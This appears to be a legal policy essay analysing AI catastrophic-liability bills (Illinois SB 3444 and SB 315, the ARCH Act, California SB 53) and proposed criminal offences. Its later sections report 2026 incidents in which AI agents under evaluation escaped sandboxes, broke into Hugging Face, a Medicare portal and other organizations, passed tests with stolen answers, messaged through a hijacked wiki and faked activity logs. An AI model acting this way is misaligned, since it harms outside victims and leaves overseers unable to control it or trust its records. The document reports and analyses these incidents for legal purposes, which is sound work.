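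Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defined "critical harm" much as New York's RAISE Act originally did. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm also had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

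The Illinois bill's shield required both a pathway, such as weapons, and a numerical threshold. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, instead lists the weapons as an alternative to the numerical thresholds, which would have extended the shield to a poisoning that killed three people.

A broad definition of critical harm gave developers more duties in New York but more protection in Illinois. SB 3444's definition was broader than New York's in one respect, since it included crimes of ordinary negligence as well as gross negligence. The Illinois bill also did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer could have argued that a hundred victims over several years added up to critical harm.

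Suppose a hacker uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's software, directs the attack step by step, and 100 patients die. The attack involves no listed weapon and a human is in charge, so the shield wouldn't apply and the families could sue the developer for negligence. If an unsupervised agent carried out the same attack, the shield could apply. This seems backwards, since the hacker deserves most of the blame in the first case, while the developer's model did everything in the second. Cases in between, such as a hacker who types one sentence and leaves the agent to work for a week, would also have led to disputes.

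### How a developer could qualify

A developer would have lost the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was only negligent. The chief executive in the pathogen example recklessly ignored her safety team's warning, so her company couldn't have used the shield. If the team had never assessed the risk, the company might have been only negligent, and the shield could have covered all 4,000 deaths.

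The developer also had to publish a safety protocol and, when it released the model, a report summarising the test results. The protocol had to include a high-level summary of how the developer tests for critical harm, secures its models and responds to problems. The developer could redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents.

The bill set no minimum standard for the precautions. For example, the protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently comply by saying it would use none. The developer had to follow the protocol before release, but its protection didn't depend on following it afterwards. A company that promised to monitor its agents but stopped a month after launch might still have qualified for protection.

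There were several ways around even these conditions:

- A developer needed neither document if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this a meaningful carve-out.
- A developer with a similar protocol counted as compliant if it agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.
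- It also counted as compliant if it let a federal agency study and evaluate its models and publish information about the results for released models.
- Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework was enough too.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed in 2024 to give a federal institute access to their models for testing, and both signed the European code in 2025. They were therefore probably close to qualifying before Cunningham filed the bill.

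### Ninety-nine victims or a hundred

Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a hospital chain's computers, alters drug doses and seriously injures 99 patients. The developer was careless but not reckless, and it published its documents. If each patient's claim is worth $5 million, the developer owes $495 million, but it may owe nothing if the agent seriously injures one more patient.

A precaution that limits the damage could then cost the developer money. If a monitoring system stopped the agent after 90 victims instead of 120, the developer's liability would rise from zero to $450 million.

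In court, the developer would try to show that as many people as possible were seriously injured, so that the harm met the threshold for the shield. Each patient would have a reason to play down the other patients' injuries. The bill didn't define "serious injury", so the outcome could depend on whether a broken wrist counts. If the hundredth patient's condition became serious only a year later, lawsuits already under way might fail. The bill didn't address what would happen to damages that the developer had already paid.

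A patient could reply that she is suing over one injury, which isn't "critical harm" because critical harm requires a hundred victims. On that reading the shield would hardly protect anyone from private lawsuits, so a court would probably reject it, but the wording allows the argument.

The risk of bankruptcy is a reasonable ground for limiting liability in the largest disasters, but SB 3444's threshold was far too low to be justified this way. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions reports in May that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. A company of that size can pay $495 million. The nuclear industry's cap also works differently, because operators owe compensation up to the cap and must be able to pay it, whereas a developer that crossed SB 3444's threshold owed nothing.

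### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI supported the bill in April. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice told Wired that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses in Illinois. In testimony, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned against inconsistent state rules and called for a federal framework. The bill would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

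Camryn Cutinello of The Daily Line reported a similar argument from Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade association. Catlin said that smaller companies struggle to keep up with different state laws, and that firms might leave Illinois if it became a "compliance outlier". This argument supports uniform safety rules better than it supports the shield, because the California and New York laws leave developers' liability to ordinary tort law and a shield would have made Illinois an outlier.

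Anthropic opposed the bill, calling the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement reproduced in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The phrase overstates the bill's reach, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless ones. Anthropic's opposition is somewhat more persuasive because it would have benefited from the shield too.

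Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, interviewed two law professors who also objected to the bill. Anat Lior said that courts dealing with highly dangerous activities don't usually consider the defendant's state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil thought the bill gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

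By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. Niedermeyer said in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She explained that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards harmonised safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement.

This is hard to accept, because the bill contained little besides the shield. Developers had to publish safety documents only if they wanted protection, and nobody could fine them for publishing nothing. The bill prohibited false statements in certifications about federal agreements but set no penalty for them. OpenAI had told CBS that it wanted state laws to carry penalties similar to those in California and New York, but SB 3444 had none.

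The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Senate repeatedly extended the bill's committee deadline and then, on 22 May, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it has apparently remained (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### The law that Illinois passed instead

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a rival bill, SB 315, which the legislature passed a week later. The vote was unanimous in the House and nearly unanimous in the Senate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

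SB 315 uses scale to define what large developers must plan for, as California and New York do. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) lists pathways to "catastrophic risk" that match California's, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions in all three states nearly identical. OpenAI calls this convergence "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws become a national standard.

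The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to unredacted material and must report significant departures from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the developer follow its own published framework. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The law takes effect in January 2027, and audits begin in 2028. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

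Developers can also comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard if the state designates one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), such a standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

SB 315 neither shields developers nor gives victims a new right to sue, and any fines go to a state fund. An earlier version of the bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable for severe emotional distress, injury or death that their models caused a child, according to Munis. McDermott's account of the final bill mentions no such provision.

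If an auditor had found that the developer ignored its own safety framework, lawyers for the 99 injured patients could still cite the audit report as evidence of negligence, even though fewer than 100 people were injured. Under SB 3444, the developer's published protocol could have helped it defeat the same lawsuit.

### Four kinds of harm in the ARCH Act

Alex Tsalidis drafted the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) as a model bill for any state to adopt, and the Future of Life Institute published it in July 2026. Its thresholds are similar but not identical to those of SB 3444.

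| | SB 3444 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of meeting the threshold | Protects the developer | Makes the developer strictly liable |
| People | 100 killed or seriously injured in total | 100 killed, or 500 with substantial injury or illness |
| Property | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Infrastructure | No separate threshold | "Significant disruption", with no number |
| Pathway | Listed weapon or autonomous crime | Any |
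| Aggregation rule | None stated | Deaths and injuries from one event or any twelve months; property damage over any twelve months |

The ARCH Act counts deaths and injuries separately, so an accident that killed 99 people and seriously injured 499 would meet neither of the first two thresholds, though it might meet one of the others. But because the Act doesn't require the harm to come about in a particular way, it could apply to bad medical advice or an ordinary dosing error, which the California and New York laws largely exclude.

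Suppose an unsupervised agent's attack kills either 99 or 100 people but doesn't disrupt infrastructure or cause $1 billion of damage. The developer has published everything SB 3444 requires.

| Developer's conduct | 99 deaths, either bill | 100 deaths, SB 3444 | 100 deaths, ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Owes nothing in negligence | Owes nothing | Owes full damages |
| Negligent | Owes full damages | Owes nothing | Owes full damages |
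| Reckless | Owes full damages, perhaps punitive ones too | Same | Same |

SB 3444 would have shielded a negligent developer from liability once 100 people had died. At the same threshold, the ARCH Act would make a developer liable even if it had been careful. It would change less for a negligent developer, mainly by removing the need to prove fault.

### Who would pay

The ARCH Act makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable, which includes whoever trained the original model, substantially retrained it or released its weights. As in Aguirre's proposal, their liability is joint and several. They then divide the cost according to how much of the harm each caused.

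Suppose one company trains a model, a second turns it into an agent, and the agent does $1.2 billion of harm. A court holds the first company 30 percent responsible and the second 70 percent. The second company has only $200 million, so the first must pay the remaining $1 billion, although its own share was $360 million. This rule protects victims if one company goes bankrupt, but not if all the companies in the chain run out of money, and the Act doesn't require insurance.

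Deployers, cloud providers, toolmakers, universities and end users are exempt from the Act if they have no controlling link to the developer. The exemption doesn't protect them from other laws. In the hospital blackout, the families could sue the developer under strict liability and also sue the hospital group for neglecting its generators. Trout's exclusive liability rule would have blocked the claim against the hospital group.

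The exemption could also produce unfair results. If a small firm removed a model's safeguards and sold it as an attack tool, the original developer, but not the small firm, would be strictly liable for the resulting catastrophe. Victims could still sue the firm under ordinary law, but they would have less reason to pursue a company with little money.

The Act voids contracts that require a customer to cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the underlying model.

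A separate clause covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It makes the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or its descendants if the harm occurs within five years of release. Supporters could argue that a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

The clause may be narrower than it looks. The general rule covers "all catastrophic harm", without mentioning foreseeability or a time limit. A developer of an open-weight model would argue that the specific clause replaces the general rule, so it owes nothing for harm in the sixth year. Victims would argue that the clause only adds to that rule. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never properly defines, so a state would have to fix the definition before adopting the text.

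### When the hundredth person dies

A court would first have to decide whether any individual can use the Act. It lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but catastrophic harm requires a hundred deaths, which no one person can suffer. A developer could therefore argue that a widow who lost her husband has no claim. That argument should fail, because the same sentence lets people sue "individually". The SB 3444 shield depended on similar wording, but there the victim would have been the one arguing that a single injury wasn't enough. A better draft would let anyone sue who was injured in an event, or a series of events, that meets the threshold.

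Another problem is how the hundredth death affects earlier victims' claims. If a medical chatbot's errors kill 99 people between January and November, their families can sue for negligence or under product liability law, which the Act preserves. If a hundredth person dies in December, all hundred deaths fall within twelve months, so the natural reading is that every family gains a strict liability claim, including those bereaved in January.

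Some of the families may already have lost in court. A developer would argue that they can't sue twice over the same death, and the families would answer that the second claim didn't exist the first time. Other families may have settled. The Act overrides contracts that limit liability, but it doesn't specify whether those include settlements. If it overrides settlements too, a developer could never be sure that an early settlement was final. Otherwise, a developer with 90 deaths on its record has a strong reason to settle quickly, before the families' claims become more valuable.

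The twelve-month period can also produce arbitrary results. If the first person dies on 1 March and the hundredth on 2 March the following year, no twelve-month period contains all 100 deaths. A model that causes eight deaths every month would cause 960 in ten years without ever meeting the threshold, because any twelve months would include only 96. At nine deaths a month, it would meet the threshold within a year.

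Still, this is a better aggregation rule than California's. An agent that attacked one hospital after another and killed 200 people in a year would clearly meet the ARCH threshold, whereas under SB 53 each attack is probably a separate incident. The rule for property damage is less clear because, unlike the sections on deaths and injuries, it doesn't state that the losses must come from a single developer's models.

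### Tracing scattered deaths

A family that relied on the twelve-month rule would have to prove the cause of at least a hundred deaths, only one of them a relative's. The developer could contest each death, for example by arguing that the person died of an incurable illness or ignored the chatbot's advice.

Courts normally ask whether something more likely than not caused a death, which can badly distort the total number of deaths attributed to it. Suppose 130 people died after following a chatbot's advice, with a 70 percent chance in each case that the advice was responsible. A court that decides each case separately could count all 130 deaths, although the expected number caused by the advice is 91. If 300 people died and the chance was 40 percent in each case, the court would count none, although the expected number is 120. A statute could allow statistical estimates for the threshold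 and require individual proof only for damages, but the ARCH Act doesn't address this.

The Institute justifies strict liability partly by arguing that victims can't prove carelessness when the developer controls the evidence. The twelve-month rule creates much the same problem, because the developer also holds the logs that show which users received dangerous advice. A class action would let the families share the work, but the Act doesn't require developers to keep those logs or presume anything against a developer that deletes them.

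The Act also leaves unclear how to count deaths from derived models. It adds up deaths from models "developed or controlled by" one frontier developer. If forty firms each modify the same open-weight model and each version kills three people, the total is 120, but the original developer could argue that it neither developed nor controlled any of those versions. The open-weight clause does not clearly resolve this.

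### What counts as significant disruption

The infrastructure threshold can be met without counting casualties. The hospital agent that brought down a regional grid would meet it even though only sixty people died. So would the shutdown of a national payment network, even if it injured nobody. The Act uses a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that their loss would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health. The Act also includes assets of similar importance to the state.

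But "significant" has no definition. A three-day blackout must qualify, but a twenty-minute failure of a city's emergency telephone line is much harder to classify, as is a cyberattack that makes a utility switch off its billing system as a precaution. The EU's AI Act avoids some of this uncertainty by requiring serious and irreversible disruption, but this excludes many blackouts. A state could instead specify how many people must lose an essential service, and for how long.

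The penalties make the vagueness matter more. The attorney general can seek up to $5 million per violation for the other kinds of harm, but an unlimited amount for harm to infrastructure, the threshold a developer would find hardest to predict.

The Act also doesn't specify which losses people can recover. After a blackout, a bakery might lose a day's sales without any damage to its property, and negligence law often doesn't compensate such losses. If everyone who loses money in a blackout is "suffering catastrophic harm", a single outage could lead to millions of claims. If only people with physical injuries or damaged property can sue, the payment network shutdown might meet the threshold but give almost nobody a claim.

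### Too broad and too narrow

The Institute compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which are dangerous even when people take care. But someone who breaks a single window while blasting must pay for it. The number of deaths doesn't change whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so if training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous in the same sense as blasting, the first death should be enough for strict liability. The threshold makes more sense as a compromise that keeps most everyday errors under ordinary law and limits the rule to a few companies.

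It does this imperfectly, because the twelve-month rule can add everyday errors together. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents 5,000 deaths a year through early diagnoses and causes 120 through mistaken ones. It meets the threshold, while a rival with a tenth of the users and twice the error rate causes 24 deaths and doesn't. The first company would be strictly liable largely because more people use its safer product. Either a pathway requirement or a threshold adjusted for the number of users would prevent this, but a pathway requirement could also exclude the families whose relatives died because of the chatbot's advice.

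Developers also have reason to worry about misuse. Under the ARCH Act, a company would owe full damages if a terrorist defeated its safeguards and killed a hundred people, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. One state's law might even apply to an attack in another country, because it only requires that people in the state could use the model. A court might find that this exceeds the state's powers.

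According to the Institute's summary, the rule applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill applies that threshold to the developer. A company that has trained one such model could therefore be strictly liable for harm from a smaller one if the smaller model works in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause a catastrophe. This is arguably better than the rule in the summary, since a small model can be dangerous.

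The bill may accidentally extend liability even further. It declares the development and release of frontier models "an abnormally dangerous activity within the meaning of the common law", and it preserves all common-law claims. Someone who was the only person injured could combine these two provisions to claim strict liability without meeting any threshold. The Institute's summary says that the designation applies only in cases of catastrophic harm, and a court would probably read the bill that way, because otherwise its thresholds would have little effect. A legislature could remove the doubt by adding that limit to the declaration.

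However, the Act does nothing about near misses. It also doesn't help the families of the 960 people who die at a rate of eight a month, unless those families can win under existing law.

A second model bill from the Institute would help them more. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats frontier models as products. It has no minimum number of victims and would apply to far more cases than the ARCH Act. A family would have to show that the model was defective, and a court would consider whether people could realistically intervene, how well the developer tested the model and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent misuse. Unlike under the ARCH Act, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable if their own conduct contributed to the harm. Developers would also have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a company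 that failed to produce them.

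## Summer 2026: real AI incidents measured against the thresholds

The hospital agent in the first section broke into other people's computers as a shortcut to finishing its task. Real AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same in 2026. No one is known to have been injured, and the damage seems tiny compared with the thresholds in the state laws and model bills. But these incidents are the best real test so far of how those thresholds apply to an agent that attacks outsiders without orders.

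### What the agents reached

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for a way to pass the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents ran code on dozens of servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Neither account gives the cost.

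Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face didn't sue, and worked with OpenAI on the repairs. But 15 states demanded records and tighter controls, and Alabama then issued a subpoena under consumer protection law, according to Slabe (2026), *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. California's attorney general also announced an investigation.

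OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its model Claude entered the real systems of three organizations. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, Claude broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic contacted the organizations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. None of the three is known to have sued.

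The Australian incident took place on 19 June, local time, but became public only in September. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Government emails cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but told the government only on 10 September, through an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Officials rated the impact as low and took the portal offline as a precaution.

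Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)), and a taskforce considered whether anyone had committed a crime (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police never investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. It therefore seems that nobody has properly tested the legal question.

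### The thresholds applied

The table uses California's SB 53 for every row except infrastructure, where it uses the ARCH Act.

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organizations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Clearly not met | Clearly not met | Clearly not met |
| More than $1 billion of property damage | Clearly not met, though the cost is unpublished | Clearly not met, though the cost is unpublished | Clearly not met |
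| Pathway: unsupervised cyberattack or escape from control | Almost certainly met | Arguable | Probably met, but arguable |
| Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not met | Probably not met, but the organizations are unnamed | Clearly not met |
| Duty to report to California | Arguable | Probably not met | Probably not met |

These incidents come closest to meeting the pathway condition. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped and then attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's case is harder to classify because a human did order an attack: staff had told Claude to break into a fictional target. Claude also reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, which barely counts as an escape. But Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, which suggests that nobody was supervising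 closely.

In the Medicare incident, the dispute would be over the word "cyberattack", which the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces don't explain. The agent read files it wasn't supposed to see and left a small test file on the server. A lawyer could argue that a cyberattack requires more than this, though most people would call it hacking.

Meeting the pathway condition has little effect unless the harm also reaches the required scale. But SB 53 concerns foreseeable risks, and a large developer will now find it harder to claim that it couldn't foresee an unsupervised agent attacking a hospital or a power grid.

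The infrastructure threshold is easy to apply to the Medicare incident, because researchers can wait for their statistics. It would have been much harder to apply to a precautionary shutdown of the system that pays doctors.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, but only California's reporting duty was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Lawfare, 24 July 2026) concluded that the definition arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

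Since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass the test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have been using every available means. Public reports at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

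The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability and, as far as anyone knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. The incident must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because an attack with limited financial loss and no injuries is far less severe than one with mass casualties.

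The case for reporting became stronger a month later. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That looks much more like deception. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", which makes it harder to deny that it demonstrated a higher risk.

By then, Jonathan Snow, an official in the California governor's emergency office, had already told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He may have been right on the evidence available, but that exposes a flaw in the rule. A developer has 15 days to report, while the evidence of faked logs became public more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce such information, so the duty to report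 shouldn't depend on already having it.

The reporting duty has an exception for evaluations, but it covers only deception that the developer designed the evaluation to elicit. Mission Local describes the duty more narrowly, as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. Under that reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during testing, when safeguards are often at their weakest.

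The other incidents were probably even further from being reportable. Anthropic had told Claude that it was attacking a simulation, and Claude mostly believed this. Anthropic also saw no sign that Claude had a goal of its own. The agent in Australia got around the government's blocks, but the SB 53 threshold requires deception of the developer.

Arnold and Llerena would make theft of a model or loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed security. Companies would have to file many more reports, but most would take little work because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit some reports later or in aggregated form, and would reserve more detailed disclosures for serious cases. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident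 Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI also disclosed the attack to the European Union's AI Office, but the European reporting duty has important gaps too.

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible because the bill set a low threshold for penalties, but the attorney general would still have had to prove that OpenAI violated one of the bill's duties.

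### When small intrusions form a pattern

After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two such disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta then reported something similar in August, and LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki to exchange messages and leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. A court would need a definition of "pattern" to decide whether these incidents form one, though most people would now say they do.

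A pattern threshold for these cases has to count events. Adding up losses over twelve months, as the ARCH Act does, wouldn't help because the death toll would be zero however many of these incidents occurred. The table applies four conditions that a legislature might include.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | Met: the German wiki, Medicare and Hugging Face, among others | Met: three organizations |
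| Same cause | Arguable | Met: a test environment with an open internet connection |
| Within twelve months | Met: May to July | Met: the earliest was in April |
| Prior notice of a similar failure | Arguable from late May | Not met before 23 July, unless it should have known |

Without the first condition, a developer could become liable because its competitors were careless. An industry-wide pattern may be a good reason to regulate, but it is weak evidence that any one company was at fault.

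Whether the second condition is met depends on how broadly one describes the cause. The causes differ in detail, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through flaws in OpenAI's own systems, while the one in Australia was doing research online. But OpenAI explained both incidents partly by saying that its models were looking for answers, and in both they went through barriers to get them. A claimant would choose the broad description and OpenAI the narrow one. Anthropic could argue that its three intrusions were one mistake with three results, not a repeated practice. A common cause helps victims combine their losses under a single-incident rule, but it could help the developer under a pattern rule.

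Prior notice is the most useful condition because it separates bad luck from carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how significant these observations were, and testing resumed after repairs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of a problem.

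The rule should also include failures that a reasonable developer would have discovered, so that it doesn't reward companies for not looking. Even then, a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the rule could give credit for incidents that a developer finds on its own and promptly reports.

The legislature would also have to decide what counts as one event. Anthropic's disclosure involves six runs, three organizations and at least 15 outside computers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The number of events depends on which of these the law counts. Counting organizations seems fairest, because each one is a separate victim. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but a threshold based on such a rate would be easier to manipulate, because a developer could lower the rate by running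 thousands more harmless tests.

A workable rule might apply to a developer if its models enter at least three outside organizations' systems without permission within twelve months, and at least one intrusion follows a similar failure that the developer knew about or should have discovered. OpenAI would probably meet these conditions, and Anthropic's case would depend on whether it should have checked its logs sooner. Three small intrusions may cause the victims very little harm, so an independent audit or a temporary ban on similar tests would be more fitting than large damages.

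### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe wants a criminal offence instead. An AI model isn't a legal person and can't commit a crime. A company can, but courts normally need an employee or manager whose conduct and state of mind they can attribute to it, and nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, generally requires someone to have entered the computer knowingly or intentionally. That requirement is a bigger obstacle than the size of the loss. Victims can sue over many intrusions if their losses, including the cost of investigation and repair, reach $5,000 within a year, and Hugging Face has almost certainly lost more than that. In a federal prosecution, the government can also add losses from a related course of conduct affecting several computers.

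Slabe's offence would avoid this requirement. A prosecutor would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, whatever the system knew or intended
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. He bases this on a 2023 British law under which a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organization proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He describes his version as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, so that the company must produce the evidence it holds.

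Including internal use matters because all of these incidents happened during internal tests or evaluations. SB 53, by contrast, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, although its definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's own use.

Whether the offence would have reached these incidents depends on the number that Slabe leaves blank. At $1 billion it would cover none of them. At $100,000, including repair costs, it might cover Hugging Face but perhaps not the Medicare portal, where the agent mostly read statistics and file names. A threshold based on unauthorized access to confidential data could cover all of them, but it would also make minor intrusions potentially criminal. (None of this could apply to the 2026 incidents themselves, since American legislatures can't create crimes retroactively.)

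If the threshold were low enough to cover OpenAI's incident, a trial would be mainly about the company's precautions. OpenAI isolated the models and repaired the first breach, but it also turned off safeguards and resumed testing after one of its teams had seen warning signs. It couldn't easily excuse itself by saying that the team hadn't alerted the right people, because the offence concerns the company's precautions as a whole. Anthropic admits that it could have checked the internet connections beforehand. That doesn't prove that failing to check was unreasonable, but a jury might well decide that it was.

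Slabe argues that a responsible developer would have little to worry about. This seems too optimistic while nobody agrees on what counts as reasonable care in testing an unreleased model. Prosecutors normally have to prove fault beyond reasonable doubt, but with the burden reversed, a jury that found it equally likely that the company was careful or careless would have to convict. This is easier to accept if the penalty is a fine or a supervised compliance programme, although a company that might have been careful would still face the public condemnation Slabe wants.

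The words "developed and deployed" also leave a gap. If a hospital group turned another company's model into a reckless agent, the group would have deployed a model it didn't develop. The offence as he describes it would apply to the developer, which might have the better defence, but not to the hospital group.

### Treating the agent as an employee

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change existing rules instead of creating a new offence. As Slabe explains the proposal, an AI system's conduct would count as a company's own, much like an employee's, if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the company's guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

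Slabe's offence could cover one large accident, but it might never cover a series of small ones unless the statute let prosecutors add their harms together. Under Diamantis's approach, a series of small harms could be the evidence of fault, and a single disaster would be harder to prosecute because it forms no pattern.

OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack wasn't its own conduct because it didn't control the agents after they escaped, though a court might answer that OpenAI had started them and could shut them down. It could also deny that it benefited, since the stolen material didn't improve the agents' scores. But employers are often liable for an employee's misguided attempt to help, and the agents were trying to complete an assigned task.

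Inferring a guilty mind would be harder. Repeated intrusions after a warning might suggest that a company had accepted the risk. But when Anthropic's three models encountered signs that their targets were real, one continued, another concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the third eventually stopped. It isn't obvious what state of mind a court should attribute to Anthropic from these mixed responses, especially with a sample of only six runs.

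Slabe objects that Diamantis's rule ignores a company's safeguards, so a careful developer could be as guilty as a careless one. He adds that a pattern may be hard to prove, and that prosecutors would still have to show that an agent's behaviour meets the definition of an existing crime. The offence he proposes handles these problems better, but it requires choosing a harm threshold. Diamantis's approach would be more useful against a company that keeps causing harm just below that threshold.

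### The case for settlement and regulators

There is a good argument against prosecuting anyone for a contained incident. Hugging Face knew better than a court what it had lost and what help it needed, and working with OpenAI was presumably faster than suing. A criminal trial could also cost far more than the damage.

Prosecution could also discourage the searches that uncovered several of these incidents. Two of the organizations that Claude entered did not know it had done so until Anthropic told them. If Anthropic's lawyers had feared criminal charges, they might have advised against reviewing the 141,006 runs, or at least against publishing the results.

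But private settlement works only if the victim knows about the intrusion and can bargain on reasonable terms. Slabe points out that Hugging Face depends on the wider AI industry and had commercial reasons not to sue. The public may never learn what a settlement contains, and other companies facing the same danger have no say in it.

Voluntary investigations also have limits. METR and Redwood agreed to examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A court would need those facts to judge whether the company took reasonable care.

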